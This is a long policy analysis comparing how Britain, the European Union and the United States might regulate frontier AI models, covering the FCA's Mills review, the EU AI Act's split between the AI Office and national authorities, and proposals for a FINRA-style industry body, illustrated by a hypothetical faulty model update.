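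Ministers were still divided over how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). On October 12, 2026, the government announced AI security measures, which included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026).

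On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign models if it legislated alone. He said such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

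Reynolds's argument is about bargaining power and does not depend on the argument from context of use. If the United States adopted mandatory testing, developers would have less reason to withhold models from Britain over a similar requirement. That would weaken Reynolds's argument but not the one from context of use, because a British medical regulator would still know more about drug doses than a regulator of models. Having no AI law also doesn't guarantee Britain access to models. Britain had no AI statute in June 2026, when the American order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 for everyone.

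### What the FCA official asked for

Sheldon Mills, the departing FCA executive director who questioned the limits of the sectoral approach, concludes in his review that the overall regulatory framework remains sound. He asks the FCA to consider a study of general-purpose models outside its remit within three to six months. The FCA could then change its guidance, recommend that the government extend its remit, or leave matters as they are. Press coverage in July 2026 made his position sound more radical than it was. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mills wanted Britain to consider whether to regulate large language models as they increasingly influenced people's financial decisions.

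Mills is concerned about the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around activities that require FCA authorisation. The Treasury sets this boundary, and the FCA can recommend changes. A bank that recommends a particular pension to a customer is inside the perimeter, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot may be outside it even when the chatbot makes a similar recommendation based on everything the customer has told it. About 26 percent of consumers in Mills's research trusted such tools for financial advice, and many did not realise that they might have no formal way to get compensation. Regulated firms also complained that they could not offer the same personal help without meeting rules that do not apply to the developers.

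He also warns that supervising firms individually may miss the effects of their shared dependence on a few models, for example if many lenders withdraw from the same group of customers at once. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has warned that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules remain sufficient, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

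Mills would respond mainly by strengthening the sectoral regulators. He identifies three sets of powers that could apply to developers, and wants the FCA to consider, in the long term, asking the government to extend them.

| Existing powers | What they can do about a developer | Mills's suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Critical third parties regime | Lets financial regulators oversee a supplier once the Treasury has designated it as critical to the financial system | Extend the FCA's powers beyond systemic problems |
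| Designated Activities Regime | Lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation | Give the FCA direct powers |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | Lets the CMA act against certain platform conduct and breaches of consumer law | Give direct powers to the FCA and other sectoral regulators |

These changes would fill some gaps but create more overlap. If the FCA, Ofcom and the CMA could all apply consumer law to the same chatbot, they might give its developer different instructions. The regulators would then need to coordinate, and their forum cannot force them to.

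In October the FCA said it was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA maintained that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit and asked their providers to display clear disclaimers, without setting a deadline. Disclaimers would correct a common misunderstanding, since 44 percent of the younger respondents to one FCA survey wrongly thought AI-generated financial information was regulated. But they would not improve the advice or give customers a right to compensation.

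Some lawyers doubt that the FCA's powers are so limited. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's position that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. If he is right, the FCA could already act against some developers, though only over the financial advice their models give.

### Ritchie's argument for one regulator of models

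In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), Oli Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, argued that adding a single regulator for the most powerful models could reduce the total burden of rules. His example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The government can ask a few developers to make their models resistant, or it can ask thousands of businesses that use those models but lack the expertise and access to do this. If several sectoral regulators each impose their own version of the requirement on those businesses, the rules also overlap.

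Ritchie would keep the sectoral regulators and add a new one for frontier AI developers. He compares this to road safety, where some rules govern how people drive and others require manufacturers to fit seatbelts. The new regulator would enforce commitments that most frontier developers have already made voluntarily, including testing before release. The government's AI Security Institute evaluates models but cannot make a developer cooperate or correct a fault. Ritchie would keep the new regulator separate from the institute so that developers would remain willing to show the institute their models.

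His argument is persuasive for faults that only a developer can repair and that matter in nearly every use. But a central regulator would save work only if sectoral regulators accepted its findings. If the FCA still required every bank to run its own jailbreaking tests, the new regulator would add work. The FCA might have good reason to require them, because a bank's assistant can move money, which gives an attacker opportunities that a test of the model alone would miss.

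Ritchie also disputes the claim that regulation would leave Britain powerless or cut off. He writes that a regulator would not have to block foreign models automatically, and that the option of refusing one would improve Britain's bargaining position. He concedes that domestic rules cannot contain every danger, since a virus designed with a foreign model would still cross the border. But such rules could keep out a model that too readily has sexual conversations with children. His case for domestic control is therefore stronger for harms from use in Britain than for the worst international risks.

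### Reaching developers through their customers

Defenders of the sectoral approach can reply that regulators already influence AI developers through the developers' customers. The FCA holds firms responsible for the AI services they obtain from third parties. A bank that might have to compensate customers for a model's mistakes has reason to demand better terms from the model's developer, such as advance notice of updates, the right to stay on an older version, access to test results and prompt warnings about faults. British bank supervisors already expect contracts for important outsourced services to include rights to information and audit. If every large bank asks for the same terms, a developer may find it easiest to offer them to all its customers.

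Duties on deployers can also prevent harm that no improvement to the model would rule out. The hypothetical bank relied on an instruction telling its assistant to discuss only the logged-in customer's account. It could instead have built the software to give the assistant access only to that customer's records. The assistant would then have had no other account data to reveal after the faulty update. A sectoral regulator can require this precaution without deciding how a language model should work, and the precaution would also guard against the next fault.

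Contracts work less well when the buyer is small. The hospital's software supplier may have to accept a developer's standard terms, especially if only a few developers offer a model good enough for the task. It may also buy access through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. Even a strong contract usually protects only the customer who signed it. A developer could give banks a month's notice of each update and everyone else none. If the supplier downloaded the model for free, there may be nobody it can require to fix a fault.

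### The Monday update in Britain

If the same update reached a British hospital and a British bank, existing regulators could deal with much of the immediate harm. If the dosing tool counts as a medical device, the MHRA could require its supplier to correct or withdraw it. The FCA could restrict the bank's use of its assistant. The bank would also normally have to report the leak of account data to the ICO within 72 hours.

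The ICO might be able to act against the developer too, because data protection law imposes security duties on companies that process personal data for others. It could not use that power to set a standard for drug doses, but the hospital would still benefit if the developer repaired the underlying fault for all its customers. The financial regulators' powers over critical suppliers would probably not help, because they apply only after the Treasury has designated a company, and a leak that affects a few customers is far from a threat to the financial system.

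The FCA and the ICO could compare reports through their forum, but the MHRA's reports would not routinely be shared there. Mills recommends that the FCA and other authorities consider a common procedure for incidents that spread through shared AI systems. This could reveal the connection between incidents sooner, especially if it included health regulators, but the regulators would still have to persuade the developer to fix the shared system.

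Ritchie's regulator might have the power to order it. He wants minimum standards of reliability as well as protection against catastrophes, so the regulator's remit could cover a fault that the FRONTIER Act would leave out. It would need evidence from the MHRA about the doses and from the FCA about the accounts, which both could provide without giving up any power. Its order would also protect customers in fields with no specialist regulator, such as a tutoring company whose product had started to ignore teachers' notes about their pupils.

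## The European Union's split between models and their uses

The European Union already has roughly the arrangement that Ritchie wants for Britain. Under its AI Act of 2024, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while market surveillance authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products built on them. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The national authorities check products that are already on sale and can order companies to correct or withdraw them.

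Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, defends this split by arguing that each party's duties should match what it can control and foresee. The developer chooses the training data and built-in safeguards and can foresee general dangers, such as a model's ability to write malware. The hospital or bank decides who uses the product and whether a person checks its output. The split also spares developers 27 separate examinations of the same model.

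### The Commission's power over models

Article 88 of the AI Act, as it appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's edition of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. Every developer must document its model and give information to companies that build on it, with somewhat lighter requirements for open-source models. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the developer must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that stem from the most advanced models.

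The Commission has four main powers over developers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can test the model itself, and ask for the source code, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It first has to consult a board of member state representatives.
- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
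- Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The power to fine developers began on August 2, 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act is weaker before a company puts a model on the market, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development at that stage. The AI Office may therefore struggle to act on a model that causes harm during a test, one of the dangers that supporters of a central authority most want it to prevent.

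The AI Office is also less independent than the national authorities below it, which the Act requires to act independently and impartially. The Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the countries where most large developers are based. The Commission could delay a case against one of these developers to avoid a trade dispute, and no national authority could bring the case instead.

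### National authorities and sectoral supervisors

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority. If it names several, one must serve as the single point of contact for the Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* assigns several fields to regulators that already supervise them. Most of these assignments concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring tools, credit scoring and AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product.

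| AI system | Supervisor under the Act |
|---|---|
| High-risk system in a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device | The authority that enforces that law |
| High-risk system that a financial institution supplies or uses in direct connection with its financial services | The national financial supervisor |
| High-risk system for law enforcement, border control, justice or elections | A data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions |
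| System made by the model's own developer, or built into a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| Other systems | A market surveillance authority that the member state chooses |

Member states can depart from the first two assignments if they ensure coordination with the usual supervisor. Authorities that supervise banks should pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank, which oversees the largest banks in the euro area.

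A national authority can see the documents and data behind a high-risk system, but it gets the source code only if other checks have proved insufficient. Under Article 79, an authority that finds that a risky system breaks the Act gives the company no more than 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict the system in its own country. The other member states and the Commission then usually have three months to object. If nobody objects, the other authorities must restrict the system too; otherwise, the Commission decides. One well-run authority can therefore protect people throughout the EU, although this procedure does not apply where product law already has an equivalent one.

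### When the model and the product come from the same company

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models underneath it. If the AI Office supervised only the models and national authorities supervised the chatbot, OpenAI would face two levels of supervision for what its users experience as one product. Article 75 therefore gives the AI Office exclusive power over an AI system when the system's provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model.

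The rule has exceptions for products under EU product law, critical infrastructure, courts, police and border authorities, and high-risk systems that financial institutions provide. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists most of these among the cases that stay with national authorities. The rule also does not cover most of an AI provider's customers. For example, if an insurer's staff use ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the insurer.

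Much of this is new. The original Act let the AI Office supervise systems whose developer had also made the model, but did not make that power exclusive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, the proposal covered systems that share a provider with their model, as well as those built into very large platforms and search engines. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extended the rule to companies in the same group. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, the wide reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision justify the change, but national authorities should keep some cases because specialised supervisors already cover them.

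The omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. The AI Office's exclusive power over these systems began on August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

Since then, the AI Office has been able to investigate these systems, enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to keep evidence. It can make a company's promises legally binding, order corrections or withdraw a system from the market. Fines can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and 3 percent for most other breaches. A company that ignores an order can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day if its annual turnover is €20 billion.

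The chapter on models contains no such power to enter premises, so the AI Office has stronger tools to inspect a developer's chatbot than to inspect the model inside it. This difference may matter little when one company makes both, because the AI Office can use what it finds in a system investigation for any purpose under the Act. It matters more when a developer sells only access to its model.

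Many of the duties these powers would enforce have not started. The omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2, 2028. For now, the AI Office can mainly enforce transparency duties and prohibitions. A new prohibition that started on December 2, 2026, covers systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

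### How requests pass between the levels

A national authority sometimes cannot judge a product without knowing more about the model behind it. For example, it might be investigating a high-risk hiring tool that ranks women lower than men with similar records. The tool's maker hands over its own documents, but the cause may lie in how the model's developer trained it, which the maker knows nothing about.

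The authority first has to make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. If it fails, Article 75 lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which enforces access and must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. An authority with an unusual theory of the fault may therefore not get the data it wants. The deadline also applies to the AI Office, not the developer. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to answer, but the fine will not get the authority the data in time.

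| Who asks | What for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| National authority | Model data it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system | 30 days |
| National authority | Action on a system under the AI Office's exclusive power | Four months to announce whether it will act |
| National authority | Use of the Commission's powers over a model | None |
| Company that builds on a model | Action against a developer that has broken the model rules | None |

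Under a new limit, the AI Office has four months to decide whether to start a case after a national authority requests one. It must take "utmost account" of the request and give reasons if it declines, but the national authority cannot then take over the case. Four months is a long time to wait for that decision alone if a product is hurting people.

The AI Office also has to notify the national authority before it restricts a system in that authority's market. If a high-risk system under the Office's exclusive power causes a serious incident, the company reports to the Office, which informs the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. The omnibus does not mention the authority in the country where the harm occurred. If an American company had its representative in Ireland and its system injured someone in Portugal, the Office would inform the Irish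 authority, but the Portuguese authority might not hear about it.

### Faults that belong to neither level

In the hypothetical Monday update, the fault lies in the model, but real cases will often be harder to place. For example, the developer's documentation might warn that the model is less reliable with long texts, and the software company might still put a patient's full history before each question. The resulting error would come from both the model's weakness and the company's design. The AI Office might then blame the product while the device authority blames the model.

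Defenders of the Act can answer that the national authority can protect patients without first settling this question. The company that sells a high-risk system is responsible for the whole system, including parts it bought, so the authority can order a correction whatever the cause. Article 82 also lets the authority act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. Once the high-risk rules start, Article 25 will require the product's maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The omnibus added fines for breaking that duty.

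This is a good answer for a single product, but the AI Office may lack grounds to order the developer to fix the model for everyone else. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but it sets no general accuracy standard for models. A developer that documents its model properly may comply with the rules even if the model misreads long records. The AI Office could try to treat the fault as a systemic risk, a term that covers some large-scale harm to public health. But the Act ties systemic risks to a model's advanced capabilities, and a failure to follow instructions is closer to a lack of capability.

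Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, also blurs the line. A company that changes a model enough becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties. Teichmann reports that scholars regard the threshold as one of the Act's largest grey areas, and he calls for guidance that might consider how much the model's behaviour has changed. Commission guidelines from July 2025 use a different indicator, whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. That test is easier to apply, and few companies will meet it, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour greatly.

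The threshold now also affects who supervises a company. If a company fine-tunes a model heavily enough to become its provider and then sells a hiring tool based on it, the model and the tool have the same provider, so supervision of the tool appears to move from a national authority to the AI Office. A technical decision about training could therefore change the company's supervisor, even though its customers still use the tool for the same purpose.

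### Uneven capacity and several authorities in one country

The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and enough staff who understand AI. The omnibus recitals cite delays in setting up many of these authorities, along with missing technical standards, as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. These delays do not show how well the authorities work once they exist.

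Weak authorities can call on a panel of independent scientists, ask EU testing bodies for technical advice, or propose joint investigations with the Commission and other countries. These arrangements should help an authority that has found a problem but cannot analyse it, though they help less if the authority has too few staff to notice the problem. The AI Office has only a promise of "adequate resources", which the omnibus makes subject to the ordinary budget process.

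Some countries will also have many authorities. Ireland planned to use 13 sectoral regulators coordinated by a new national AI office, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's 'Digital Omnibus' Threatens to Weaken AI Act*. An Irish company whose product serves both schools and employers might have to deal with more than one of them. The single point of contact makes it easier for Brussels to reach the right regulator, but it cannot settle a dispute between two other authorities. Article 74 requires member states to "facilitate coordination" among their authorities without specifying how, so Ireland could give its national office authority over the regulators while another country only arranges meetings.

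Giving one national body all the work would avoid such disputes, but at the cost of the existing regulators' expertise.

### Overlap with product safety and data protection law

A medical device that contains AI has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device law. EU lawmakers argue that the laws do not duplicate each other, because the AI Act deals with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Companies can combine the paperwork for the two laws, and the authority for medical devices normally enforces both.

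The omnibus is meant to reduce the remaining overlap. By August 2027, the Commission must identify cases where product law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties. For machinery, the omnibus removes most of the AI Act's direct rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The omnibus therefore moved machinery towards the sectoral approach, while giving the AI Office more power over chatbots.

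Removing overlap can also cut off information. To avoid double reporting, Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act. They report deaths and injuries under medical device law instead. A report of a wrong dose therefore goes into a system designed for faulty devices and may never reach the people who supervise the model.

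Data protection law still applies in full, so a leak of personal data from an AI product could interest both a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority, and their demands may conflict. Teichmann points out that companies using high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, and that storing personal data in those logs raises data protection questions. The logs help investigators trace errors, but they also hold personal data that can leak. Teichmann wants the two kinds of authority to issue joint guidance.

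The omnibus encourages cooperation between such authorities but also restricts it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. Under the recitals on very large platforms, however, officials need the company's agreement to use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the EU's platform law, or the reverse. The Commission enforces both laws against these platforms, so one of its teams may hold evidence that another cannot use. The restriction protects companies from handing over information for one purpose and facing a fine for another, but it also lets a company under investigation limit which evidence officials can combine.

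### The Monday update in the EU

If the faulty update reached a European hospital and bank today, most of the immediate response would fall under older laws on medical devices, banking and data protection, as in Britain. But the EU would also have a regulator, the AI Office, with specific powers over the developer's model. The software company could complain to the AI Office that the developer had not kept it informed about the model's limitations. The AI Office could then demand test results and, if those were not enough, examine the model. If the documentation no longer matched the model, the AI Office could make the developer correct the documentation, which would warn every customer that relied on the model. The AI Office would probably have to argue that the fault was a systemic risk before it could order a repair. The developer might repair the model anyway to avoid a long investigation.

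The device authority should have a stronger position from August 2028. The dosing tool would probably count as high-risk, so its maker would have to meet a standard of accuracy and have an agreement with the model's developer about information and access. The authority could act against the tool at once and get data about the model within 30 days. But a tool already on sale by then comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether the developer's update to the underlying model would change the tool's design, and the maker could argue that it had changed nothing.

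The bank's assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category, which includes credit scoring but not answering questions about an account. The bank's supervisor therefore could not use the 30-day procedure, even though the same update had caused both problems. The bank would benefit if the device authority's inquiry led to a repair, but no article clearly requires anyone to tell the bank's supervisor about the inquiry.

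## The case for an industry-funded body supervised by an existing agency

The EU's AI Office is a government body, but several American proposals from 2026 would give similar work to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a public agency's supervision. The proposals are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. Supporters expect such a body to hire better specialists and update its rules faster than an agency could. It is less certain that the body would be strict with the companies that pay for it.

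### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit corporation supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join it. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer could choose among licensed verifiers. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

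FINRA writes rules on matters such as customer protection, record-keeping and the supervision of employees, and files them with the SEC. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and then SEC approval, a process that often takes a few months. For example, the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) covers amendments on underwriting and private share sales that FINRA filed on January 22. Comments closed on February 20, and a later SEC document gives April 30 as the extended deadline for the SEC to decide or open further proceedings. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

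FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. Penalties include fines, repayments to customers and, at the most severe, a permanent ban from the industry. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also enforce the law against a firm directly, so it can act if FINRA doesn't.

Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people, with one seat for the chief executive, ten for the industry and the rest for the public.

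### The 2026 proposals

Mark Thomas, then a Harvard law student, proposed a FINRA for AI on the legal site Lawfare in April 2026. He argued that a developer that delays a model to test it loses customers to rivals that don't. Compulsory membership would hold every developer to the same standard, and a statute could protect developers' cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Thomas wanted to build on the Frontier Model Forum, an association that already includes most leading developers.

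Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization". At first, outside auditors would only check each year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. Once common standards existed, the auditors would test models against them.

On July 14, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body that would test models for dangerous abilities and could coordinate a slowdown among developers (*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*). He wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

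Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to the version of the report that Claims Journal carried, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan's funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

| Proposal | Supervisor | Testing before release |
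|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | A new federal agency | Mandatory |
| Google, June | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | By the developer at first, with outside audits of models later |
| Hassabis, July | The federal government, with no agency named | Voluntary at first, then mandatory |
| Treasury plan, July | SEC | Unclear |

The administration was reportedly still considering the idea in early September (Washington Examiner, *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). Later that month, Bessent said the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). As of early December, the administration does not appear to have adopted the plan or publicly dropped it.

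Bessent's refusal matters for a voluntary body because some proposals for private regulation offer companies protection from lawsuits if they join. Without that protection, the government would need another way to attract members. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that follow the body's standards.

### Pay, speed and technical skill

The strongest practical argument for an industry-funded body is that it could pay enough to hire good AI engineers. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that one costs about $1 million a year, far more than the civil service pays. The body could also borrow developers' researchers, who know things about training and testing that outsiders rarely see.

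Supporters also expect faster rules. Under Thomas's design, the body could change a test as soon as developers learned to pass it without making their models safe, and the supervising agency would review the change afterwards. Major rules would take longer. The extended deadline for a decision on FINRA's January filing was more than three months after its submission, and an AI developer might release more than one model in that time.

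Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but he argues that it never has. This is only partly right, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, already funds itself with fees from banks and sets its own pay scales. However, its salaries are far below $1 million, and it must follow the usual federal rulemaking procedures.

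His other argument is that a private board would be more independent of the president than an agency. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The president would not have that power over a private board, so a president who disliked a test result could not simply replace the people responsible for it. The president could still put pressure on the supervising agency, which would approve the body's rules and budget.

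### Which agency should supervise

The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organisations since 1934, and no other agency has as much experience of approving their rules and hearing appeals from their members. It knows much less about frontier models. In 2024, for example, it penalised two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, but such cases depend on what a firm told investors and don't require testing a model. Thomas writes that the SEC lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for handling secrets that it would need to evaluate cyber or biological threats.

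Protecting secrets would be a new problem for a body modelled on FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced secrets that matter to national security. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, like the SEC, has explicit statutory power to oversee self-regulatory organisations and delegate authority to them. It supervises the National Futures Association, which most firms that handle customers' futures trades have to join, under a power that Congress created in 1974. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a press report, wrongly states that the SEC is the only federal agency with such power, which makes the choice of the SEC look almost unavoidable.

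Oversight of the electricity grid is another counterexample. Under a 2005 law, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes and enforces reliability standards for power companies. The commission can approve a standard, send it back or order the corporation to propose one on a particular subject. It cannot write standards itself, so it has less control than the SEC has over FINRA.

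Each of these statutes covers one industry. The SEC's powers over FINRA concern securities firms, so the SEC could not use them to make AI developers join a similar body. Congress would have to pass a new law to make membership compulsory, whichever agency it chose as supervisor, so the SEC's advantage is experience rather than legal authority.

By July Thomas had dropped his idea of an entirely new agency, which could take years to set up, and preferred to turn part of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into the supervisor. He rejected the Department of Energy because it lacked a regulatory culture, the Treasury because it was too distant from the technology, and committees of several agencies because they had been cumbersome. The testing centre has the most relevant skills, but it is a weak foundation at present. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn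 reports that the centre was thought to have lost influence in disputes within the administration over who should lead on AI.

### The risk of capture

Critics can point to the SEC's 1996 finding that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market adequately and that firms trading there had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC's order required substantial public representation in the predecessor's governance. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that in November 2026 FINRA asked to reverse the public majority, so that industry members would outnumber public members by one or two seats. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page confirms that FINRA filed a change to its by-laws, but not those numbers.

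FINRA argues that the old conflict is gone because it no longer owns Nasdaq, and that its professional staff control enforcement decisions. Even if FINRA is right, its request is awkward for supporters of a similar body for AI, since Thomas treats an independent majority as a primary defence against capture. Congress could require that majority by statute so that the body and its supervisor could not remove it on their own.

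Critics also say FINRA is too lenient. Kahn reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. A consulting firm, SLCG, thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding misconduct, but a former head of enforcement at FINRA also said FINRA's fines were too low.

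An AI body would depend on far fewer companies than FINRA does. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms with little effect on its income, whereas Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. He would therefore fund it through a levy on companies that sell computing power. The levy would reduce the body's dependence on AI developers less than it seems to, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon both develop models and are among the largest sellers of computing power.

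Thomas replies that the public can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000, and that developers will want the body to scrutinise their rivals. Developers have that incentive when a rule burdens one of them more than another, but not when they all want the same thing, such as shorter tests before release. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes a more direct safeguard, paying for the writing of safety specifications entirely with money from outside the industry. Developers could still fund the testing equipment.

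Others would keep the private body's role small. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulatory organisations can be part of AI regulation but cannot replace public oversight.

### Private bodies with public power

If developers needed the body's approval to release a model, a private organisation could cost a company billions of dollars by refusing. US courts generally allow private bodies to help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that loose supervision may be unconstitutional, but close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

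He finds this pattern in the history of the SEC. William O. Douglas, an early chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Self-regulation then fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change self-regulatory organisations' rules. The courts may require even more government review. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place.

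Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises the more sweeping objection that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution requires the president, courts or department heads to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, with Senate approval for the most senior. FINRA's staff enforce federal law without such an appointment. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a pending court case. If the courts accepted it, an AI body's governors would probably need official appointments, and might lose the protection from the president that Thomas values.

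Frazier proposes letting private bodies develop standards and run tests, while a federal agency makes or promptly reviews any decision to punish a developer or block a model. This would weaken both constitutional objections. But an agency needs its own experts to properly review a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon, which is a reason to prefer a technically skilled supervisor over the SEC.

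### Sectoral regulators and the Monday update

Most of these proposals would leave sectoral regulators alone. Google wants existing law, with some amendments, to govern everyday uses such as chatbots, and Thomas would confine the private body to catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that a company that proposes this boundary helps decide what counts as an AI problem.

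Frazier would involve existing agencies more directly. He proposes several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. The federal cybersecurity agency could supervise one, and the Department of Health and Human Services could supervise another for biological risks. The Commerce Department's testing centre would set minimum standards for all of them. Developers of general-purpose models might then have to satisfy several bodies, and Frazier warns that some developers would look for the most lenient one.

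The hypothetical Monday update would probably fall outside the Google and Thomas plans, because wrong doses and leaked account data are neither weapons nor catastrophes. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities after release. The bank's leak might count as a critical vulnerability if attackers could exploit it, and a repair would then help the hospital too. But the dosing errors alone probably would not count.

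If Congress gave the body power over ordinary reliability, the body could act faster than most agencies. It could add a test of how well models follow instructions in long documents, and require developers to warn customers before an update and keep the previous version available. But its members would be the developers, so businesses that use the models, such as hospitals, banks and software companies, would have no vote on those rules unless Congress reserved some of the independent seats for them.

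## The case for security agencies coordinated by the White House

A president can direct existing agencies by executive order, whereas an industry-funded body could not make AI developers join unless Congress passed a law. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an order that put the Treasury and two security departments in charge of examining frontier models, in consultation with White House officials.

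The case for this approach starts with security agencies' knowledge of hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough cybersecurity abilities. A criminal group or foreign government could use such a model to attack many hospitals, banks and power companies at once. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American military ones, knows how such attackers work. The FDA and the bank regulators know much less about hacking.

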